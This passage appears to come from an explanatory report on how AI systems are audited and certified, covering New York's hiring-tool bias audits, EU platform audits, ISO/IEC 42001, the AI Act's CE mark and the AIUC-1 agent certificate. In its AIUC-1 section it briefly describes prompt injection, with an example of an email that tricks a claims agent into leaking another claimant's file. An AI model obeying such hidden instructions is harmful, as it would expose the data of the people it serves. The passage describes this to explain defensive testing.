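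These figures come from an academic literature search in November 2024, so they do not show how often commercial auditors follow a standard today. They suggest that researchers had proposed many more methods than they had tried, at least for faults between the parts of a system. The council could hire a competent firm to audit the welfare model, but would have to read the contract closely to find out what the firm meant by an audit.

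## What happened when audits became compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require companies to commission independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it specifies what the audits must contain. Researchers soon began collecting the audits, interviewing the auditors and counting the employers that published nothing. In December 2025, a state auditor reported on how well the city had enforced the law. The results were poor, but many of the problems arose outside the audits, so more careful auditors could not have fixed them.

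### Who must have an audit?

The duty applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for a job or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law covers jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office. It applies to software that screens out applicants early, but not to software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because they are not yet applicants.

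An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. But DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, so anyone who meets these conditions can do the audit.

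The law places no duty on the vendor that built the tool. The vendor may commission an audit, but the employer must ensure that one is done. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study by Groves and colleagues, attributes this choice mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are probably based elsewhere. The employer therefore has to produce an audit of software whose data and inner workings it may not have access to.

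Whether a tool is covered also depends on how the employer uses it. The audit requirement applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a human decision. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. One interviews the top 20 applicants, while the other gives the ranking the same weight as a recruiter's notes. Only the first needs an audit, although the software may be equally biased at both companies.

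### What the auditor calculates

The law requires an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance, by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

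That result just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of illegal discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is higher.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 has complied once it publishes the figure and gives the required notices, and it can keep using the tool under this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

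Some tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of everyone in the sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The rules don't require the auditor to calculate this second ratio.

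### What missing data can hide

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor has to report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose that in the first example there were also 40 applicants of unrecorded sex, of whom 4 advanced. The women's ratio then depends on who those 40 people were:

| Assumption about the 40 | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's impact ratio |
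|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the law allows | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All were women | 50/100 = 0.50 | 44/140 = 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Half were women, and 2 of each sex advanced | 52/120 = 0.43 | 42/120 = 0.35 | 0.81 |
| All were men | 54/140 = 0.39 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 1.00 |

The 40 were probably not all women, so 0.63 is a worst case rather than an estimate. But only 10% of these applicants advanced, compared with 45% of the others, and an auditor should ask why.

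Missing demographic data are common. Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded sex or race, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

The audits gave the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them advanced, so the researchers calculated how far the published ratios could move if none or all of them did. In the example, the ratio could range from 0.57 to 1.14, which is wider than the table suggests. When the researchers assigned all the unknown applicants to one group at a time, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. These percentages measure how often a breach of the four-fifths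 rule remained possible despite a reassuring ratio, not how many tools broke the rule.

DCWP does not let auditors infer an applicant's missing sex or race, for example from their name. This avoids wrong guesses about individuals. But auditors could still publish the selection rate for applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and a range for each ratio, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

### Why did so few employers publish an audit?

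Several months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit report, 13 had published a notice, and only 11 had published both.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such a tool, may have correctly decided that its tool was exempt, or may notify applicants by email. It may also have broken the law, whether because it had never heard of it, started using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or hid a bad result. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart without knowing what software the employer uses and how much weight it gives the output. Wright and colleagues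 use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot establish whether an employer has complied.

The study also has limits. Its sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and 124 of the 391 had no opening in New York at the time. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the search had missed, which suggests that an ordinary applicant would miss them too. The remaining employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

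Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. They blame industry lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules on behalf of civil society groups, so they were not neutral. But ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* also reports that several companies put their audits aside after the final rules changed the definition in April 2023, saying that humans had enough say in their decisions.

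Employers also had a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. The highest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer, while publishing nothing risks a smaller fine from an agency that may not know the tool exists.

The published results fit this explanation. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the Cornell sample had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the study began. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about the report, and may have stopped using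 the tool. The published audits are clearly not a random sample of hiring software, though this evidence does not prove that employers systematically hid bad results.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios more often, with at least one below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. This is consistent with the earlier result because each report contains many ratios, about 30 in the Cornell study, so a small share of low ratios could be spread over many reports. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were for racial groups or for combinations of race and sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's, while the rest showed no clear pattern.

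Some of the audits were bad. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when the tool has too little real data for a statistically significant audit, but DCWP has set no requirements for test data. At least one audit used a random-number function to generate scores for invented applicants. Random scores produce similar results for all groups, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, every group had an identical selection rate. About 16% of the reports used test data, and for a further 9% the researchers could not tell what data the auditor had used.

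Real data can also be uninformative. DCWP lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hired for different jobs. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. If 300 of 100,000 applicants came from one employer, a serious disparity among those 300 would hardly change the published ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical results in several employers' audits of tools from HireVue, the video-interview company, and thought these probably came from the same analysis. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

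Auditors interpreted even the impact ratio differently. Since the auditor divides by the highest rate, no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. The usual reason was disagreement about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This prevents a few applicants from producing an extreme ratio, but in the Cornell study it removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

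The reports also left out basic facts. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62% they could not identify the job. Some companies nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but its public report did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

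Two of the six researchers who wrote *Auditing the Audits* work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring software. However, the team published its data and code, so critics can check the figures.

The audits cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination, which is the most important question. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with one from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and employers often erased the previous report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, a ratio could have changed because the vendor improved the tool, different people applied or the auditor chose different data.

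Wright and colleagues think the law may still do some good by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. The company that stopped using such tools in New York is one example, but its applicants may be no better off, because the law doesn't require audits of the human recruiters who replaced the software.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. It told the City Council that it had not received many about Local Law 144 and was taking an "education-first approach". The low number of complaints is not reassuring, because applicants can't easily recognise a violation and report it. DCWP asks in its guidance for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer has broken the law by not sending a notice.

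The New York State Comptroller, whose office had earlier criticised the city's governance of its own AI, then audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors phoned 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The sample may have been only 12 calls, according to a technology vendor's blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, which adds that the city received only two complaints in two years. In one test, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

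DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has confirmed that all 17 were violations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that DCWP's reviewers missed problems. The Comptroller also found that the reviewers had used neither their own enforcement workbook nor the city's technology experts.

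All 32 companies had published something, so the review could not detect the most basic violation of using a tool without any audit. Wright and colleagues understood the law to give DCWP no power to look for such cases on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had that power and rarely used it.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, checks on whether companies renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells Local Law 144 audits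 and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI also did the audits behind about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, including those of the HireVue tools with identical results.

Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a more aggressive DCWP with a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and data analysis division. The agency's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. These changes make penalties for missing audits more likely, but they do not show that any employer has paid one. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare.

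The City Council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and a bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online complaints portal. The Council's tracker last listed the bill as in committee.

### Which problems could a better auditor solve?

Some of Local Law 144's disappointing results are evidence against audits, but others would remain even if every auditor did perfect work. Critics of the law often treat both kinds as evidence against audits.

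| Problem | Source of the problem | Could a better auditor solve it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores for invented applicants | Auditing | Yes | Minimum requirements for test data |
| Unknown sex or race | Auditing and data collection | Partly, by reporting a range | Compulsory results for unknown applicants |
| Ratios based on the median score | The measure in the law | Only by doing more than the law requires | Ratios at the cut-offs employers use |
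| Vendor withholds data | Access | No | A right of access for the auditor |
| Employer decides that its tool is exempt | Scope and discretion | No | A definition based on what the tool produces |
| Employer hides a bad audit | Publication and enforcement | No | A duty to file every audit with DCWP |
| Tool with a very low ratio stays in use | No duty to act on results | No | A minimum ratio, or a duty to justify a low one |
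| Complaints do not reach DCWP | Enforcement | No | Trained helpline staff and inspections without a complaint |

The definition is probably the most important of these, because employers outside it don't need an audit. Wright and colleagues would have it cover any system that turns an applicant's data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove most of employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them. It would also require audits from employers that barely look at the score, but the cost might be modest if many of them could share a vendor's audit.

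A minimum ratio is harder to judge. Wright and colleagues suggest that even an arbitrary minimum could give job seekers some protection from the worst tools. But if the minimum were 0.80, an employer whose software scored 0.79 would have a strong reason to look for data that give 0.81. Auditors can already choose the period, the pool of employers and sometimes the test data, so the city would have to restrict those choices before setting a minimum.

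A safe harbour, which would protect employers that publish their results from lawsuits, might encourage more of them to publish, but rejected applicants would lose the chance to use the audit in court. Filing audits confidentially with DCWP would avoid part of this trade-off, because the agency would see the bad results even though job seekers would not.

### How Europe audits large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids several of these problems. It requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services use AI to recommend and moderate content, but the audits cover their duties under the Act more generally.

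| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies are covered | In practice, the employer | The European Commission, which publishes a list |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Whether the platform meets its duties, including how it assesses and reduces risks |
| Auditor's access | No specific right | The platform must provide relevant data, open its premises and answer questions |
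| Verdict | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| After a bad result | No duty to change anything | The auditor recommends changes, and within a month the platform must set out how it will make them or justify refusing |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | Reports go to regulators, and the public gets a version without confidential material |

The public list makes the biggest difference, because anyone can see when a listed platform has not published an audit report, so null compliance hardly arises. The Commission can keep such a list because it deals with a few dozen very large services, while New York City has many thousands of employers and no record of the software they use.

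The European auditors have a harder task, however. Calculating an impact ratio takes a single division, but no formula can show whether a platform has done enough to reduce risks to elections or to children's health. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different opinions from the same evidence. The European audits also attract different firms. When Groves and colleagues conducted their interviews, the management consultancies that offered audits under the European law were doing none under Local Law 144.

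The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as employers do in New York, but the Act prohibits fees that depend on the result and limits the other services the auditor may sell to the platform. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but not on the basis of a negative opinion alone. The Commission must first open its own proceedings and establish a breach.

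## What does a certificate for an AI system or its maker certify?

The European platform audits end in a report that someone has to read. With certification, most people can rely on the certifier's statement for a year or more without reading a report, but they may not know what the certifier examined.

If the vendor of the city's welfare model adds "ISO 42001 certified" to its brochure, the city's data lead could easily think the certificate covers the model, although the certifier may never have tested it.

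### Certifying an organisation or a product

An assessor certifies a smoke alarm by testing that kind of alarm, for example by measuring how much smoke sets it off. Certifying the manufacturer's management system instead involves examining how the company sets goals, assigns jobs, and finds and corrects defects. A manufacturer with a good management system can still sell a bad alarm, though it should then notice and recall it. The general rules for certifiers therefore forbid companies to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging. A badge next to a software product's name on a web page can also give the wrong impression that the product itself was certified.

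Four schemes that buyers of AI may come across differ in what the assessor looks at:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who the assessor is | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management system for AI | A certifier | Three years, with yearly visits |
| CE mark under the EU's AI Act | A high-risk AI system and the quality system behind it | Often the provider itself | Until the provider substantially modifies the system, or an outside assessor's certificate expires |
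| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | The scheme's owner and an audit firm | One year, with tests every quarter |
| SOC 2 report | A service company's controls, such as those on access to data | An accounting firm | The report covers a past date or period |

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Neither issues certificates, so a vendor that wants to be certified has to hire a certifier.

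The vendor first declares which activities and AI systems its management system covers (its "scope"). If it sells one model for welfare and another for parking fines, it could include only the parking model and still get a valid certificate. The vendor then assesses its risks and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the safeguards ("controls") it uses and justifies any it leaves out. The standard's annex contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. They include assessing how a system may affect people and recording where the data came from.

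The vendor audits itself before the certifier does. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a certifier's sales page, also suggests a preliminary "gap analysis" by the certifier, so that the vendor can correct weaknesses before the official process begins. This preparation is sensible, but it means that a clean result may partly reflect practice for the audit.

The official audit has two stages, explained in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The stages are four to eight weeks apart, according to *ISO 42001 Audit*, a guide by CertPro, a company that sells compliance services. The last column of the table applies the process to the welfare vendor.

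| Step | What the certifier does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Reviews the documents and the design of the management system | Reads the vendor's procedure for testing models for bias |
| Stage 2 | Checks whether the management system works in practice | Asks for recent test reports and interviews the staff who approved the releases |
| Surveillance, one and two years later | Makes a shorter visit | Looks at complaints since the last visit and how the vendor dealt with them |
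| Renewal, after three years | Repeats the full assessment | Reviews the procedures, reports and staff roles again |

Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, according to another guide from the Cloud Security Alliance. If the vendor does not meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. A major nonconformity raises doubt about whether the management system works at all, for example because nobody has ever assessed how the models affect people. The vendor must correct it before getting the certificate. For a minor one, such as a single missing signature, the general rules let the certifier accept a plan for correcting it, so a newly certified company may still have known lapses.

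During surveillance visits, the auditors focus on how the company operates, evaluates and improves its management system, and recheck only a sample of the controls. If they rechecked ten of the 38 controls on the first visit and ten others on the second, they would not recheck the remaining 18 until the renewal.

### Who checks the certifier?

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers should look for one from an accredited certifier. An accreditation body assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff needed specific competence criteria because the market was new. BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. According to the IEC's abstract (2025), the requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 help certifiers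 demonstrate "competence, consistency and reliability".

The market for certificates started before these rules were final. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, to another audit firm, Schellman. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025. A buyer who sees an early certificate could ask whether the accreditation body has since assessed the certifier against the new standard.

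More firms have joined since, including the accounting firm Aprio, which received its accreditation in July 2026. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* listed the uses of a certificate, including answering buyers' requests for proposals and passing their security reviews. These are good commercial reasons to get certified, but a company can have them without wanting to change how it develops AI.

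### How a certified company can sell a faulty model

Suppose again that the welfare model wrongly flags 12% of people with irregular incomes and 4% of others. Its vendor could still be certified without anyone cheating.

The simplest explanation is that the vendor left the welfare model out of scope, but the model could also be in scope. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to decide which risks it will accept, and sets no maximum error rate. If the vendor decided that a gap of up to ten percentage points was tolerable, wrote down its reasons and monitored the gap, an auditor might find that it had followed its own process. The auditor could object that the reasons were poor or that the vendor had overlooked the effect on claimants, but could not say that the model had exceeded a limit in the standard.

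Auditors also work from samples. They might read the files on the parking model and never open those on the welfare model. Even if they examined the welfare model in March, the vendor could release a worse version in April, and the next visit might be 11 months away. The city might also be at fault if it set too low a score for triggering an investigation.

The certificate is still useful. A company with a working management system should record any claimant's complaint that reaches it, find the cause and correct the model. The city can also use the certification to request specific evidence, such as the scope, the statement of applicability, the latest surveillance findings and the bias tests for the version it is buying. A vendor with a working system should have all of these at hand, although it may consider some of them confidential.

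### What the CE mark will mean for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act regulates AI partly as a product. A "high-risk" system has to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling it, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) has to complete a conformity assessment. Who carries out the assessment depends mainly on what the system is for:

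| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for decisions about welfare, jobs, education or credit, and most other listed uses | The provider, by "internal control" | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
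| Biometric systems in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products already under EU safety law, such as lifts | Usually the outside body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has approved for this work. For biometric systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public regulator does the assessment instead. The duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026.

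If the city were in the EU, a model that helps decide whether to stop a benefit would be high-risk, and its vendor would assess it without an outside body. The vendor of software that ranks job applicants would do the same. The European system relies on self-assessment in these areas, but the legal obligation behind it is stronger than for the voluntary tools.

Under internal control, the provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets them too. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after the sale match the documentation. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database in most cases, and adds the CE mark, which can be digital.

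The mark therefore means that the provider takes responsibility for claiming that its system complies with EU law. It is not a quality award, and an authority may not have examined the system. But the declaration identifies who has to answer for the system. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, and regulators can demand it, order corrections and take a system off the market. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Whether this makes providers careful will depend on how often regulators check the documentation. New York's experience with complaints is a warning, because a claimant cannot read the documentation and may not know what to complain about.

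A notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation. It can demand the training data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory and, if necessary, get access to the trained model. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, with periodic audits during that time. The CE mark then carries the body's identification number, so a buyer can check whether an outsider took part.

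Providers have some discretion over whether the rules apply to them. A system for one of the listed uses is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, and the provider makes the initial judgement. New York's employers used similar discretion to treat their tools as exempt. But European providers must document their reasons and show them to a regulator on request, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

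An update requires a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor that retrains its welfare model every month could therefore describe in advance what may change and within what limits. If those limits were vague, the first assessment might cover many later versions.

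### The missing European standards

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number, so providers need standards that explain what to measure and how. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's official journal. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

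These standards are late. In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management systems, went out for public comment only in October 2025, and the two bodies then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was a major reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also affects who assesses a system, because a provider of biometric systems cannot choose internal control until there are standards or specifications to follow.

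An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption that a system complies with the EU AI Act. European standards bodies wrote a separate standard for quality management because the Act is meant to protect people from particular products, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation weigh risks against its own objectives. The vendor could use many of the same records for both standards.

### AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents

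An AI agent is a system that produces text and also takes actions, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a certification scheme for agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the startup launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover risks that older certificates leave out, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. If the city used an agent to answer claimants' emails, an attacker might use an email to trick it into sending back another claimant's file.

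According to a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the agent with realistic attacks, looking for invented facts, leaked data, harmful output and unsafe use of tools. Auditors then examine the evidence and decide whether the vendor meets the standard. BSI and Schellman both sell this audit, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* and Schellman's announcement. Fin, a certified vendor of customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and that the technical tests recur at least every three months.

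Quarterly testing suits AI better than a yearly audit alone, because an agent's behaviour can change whenever its developer replaces the underlying model. But an agent that changes every week would still go through about 12 versions between tests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also suggests checking which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to submit. Some controls on safety and society involve judgement, and a vendor may be able to meet them with documents alone.

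Several well-known companies have used the scheme. In August 2026, KPMG announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, one of its AI products. According to CFO Dive, the company said that more than 900 technical tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities in the product. In November, the financial software company BlackLine announced that it had also received a certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

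An agent can pass 900 tests and still fail many times in use. If the tests were a random sample of its ordinary work and it failed none of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.33% at 95% confidence, because an agent with that rate would pass all 900 about one time in 20 (0.9967⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 100,000 requests a month, it would fail about 330 times. If the tests covered nine kinds of failure with 100 tests each, the upper limit for any one kind would be about 3%. Real tests are deliberately difficult rather than randomly sampled, so ordinary failures may be rarer than this, but an attacker may also try something the testers did not think of.

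AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. An ISO 42001 certifier, by contrast, follows a standard that others wrote and answers to a separate accreditation body. Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of credit-rating agencies, whose inflated ratings of the companies that paid them contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money when a certified agent caused an insured loss. That argument is weaker if another company bears most of the loss. *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by the security vendor Mindgard, describes AIUC as earning commission on policies that an insurance carrier underwrites.

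Endorsements of the scheme are not fully independent either. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began listing AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry of providers, which also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The alliance is a technical contributor to AIUC-1.

### Joining AIUC-1 to SOC 2

Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing, confidentiality and privacy. The report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls in scope for a stated period, as Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains, although people often call it a certification. For a company that hosts the city's data, the accountants might check whether former employees lose their access promptly, but they would not normally attack an AI agent to see whether it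 leaks that data.

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments for AI agents. A buyer would get the accountants' opinion on the company's controls and the results of the quarterly attacks on the agent that AIUC-1 requires. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Both partners have an interest in this claim, since AIUC sells the certification and the AICPA's members sell the examinations.

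The offering is still a pilot, with the full launch expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy. The SOC 2 criteria may also change around then. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reports that the AICPA is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027.

A larger market could also make SOC 2's existing problems worse. The Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that a push for high volumes of "fast and easy" SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. An AI vendor that wants a certificate quickly to help it make sales is likely to find this kind of work attractive.

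### Do certified organisations do better?

AI certification is too new for studies of its effects. Researchers have spent decades studying two older management-system standards, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on the environment. Companies get certified to these in much the same way as to ISO/IEC 42001.

Better companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability* (Heras, Dick and Casadesús, 2002) compared 400 certified firms in Spain with 400 uncertified ones over several years. The certified firms performed better, but there was little evidence that they had improved after certification. Apparently, successful firms had been more likely to get certified. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified AI vendors would have the same problem.

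In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel tried to reduce selection bias by matching companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. In their sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, adopters were much more likely to survive, and the surviving adopters had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching cannot rule out that the adopters had better managers or more ambitious plans. Still, the results suggest that certification can accompany large business gains but only small improvements in worker safety, which the standard was not designed to improve.

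ISO 14001 is a closer comparison for the welfare model, because pollution mainly harms people who are not the company's customers. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and record of legal compliance. This is encouraging because ISO 14001 does not set emission limits, just as ISO/IEC 42001 does not set error rates.

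Other certified companies change little. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified industrial organisations in Canada and found that much of the activity around the standard was ceremonial. Employees could prepare audit documents that had little to do with their daily work, which researchers call decoupling. The nine cases show that companies can pass certification audits this way, but not how common it is. An AI vendor could do the same by having one employee write all the impact assessments in the month before the certifier's visit.

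Customers may influence which of these happens. Christmann and Taylor surveyed certified companies in China for *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006). The companies seemed to choose how thoroughly to follow the ISO 9000 standards based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and whether they expected to be punished for falling short. The survey shows only associations, so careful companies may have attracted demanding customers.

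The findings apply best to ISO/IEC 42001, which has a similar structure and audits. They apply much less to the CE mark or AIUC-1, where assessors look at a particular system. Even for ISO/IEC 42001, there are reasons to expect weaker results. The American facilities operated under the Clean Air Act, and a public agency collected data on their emissions, so a certified plant that polluted more could attract attention. Hardly anyone collects comparable figures on wrongly stopped benefits. A factory's equipment may also stay the same for years, while an AI vendor can replace its model several times between audits.

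The results from China suggest that a certificate is more useful if the city asks each year for the bias tests and the record of corrections, and is prepared to end the contract over them. This gives the vendor a reason to keep the management system working between audits, whereas it has little reason to do more than pass the audit if the city simply accepts the brochure's claim of certification.

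## What makes an outside assessor's verdict believable?

Suppose the city asks the vendor of its welfare model for bias tests, and the vendor sends a favourable report from an outside assessor. The city has good reason to believe the report only if the assessor was able to find faults and willing to report them. That depends on at least six conditions:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
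| Independence from the payer | The assessor plays down a fault to keep the vendor's business |
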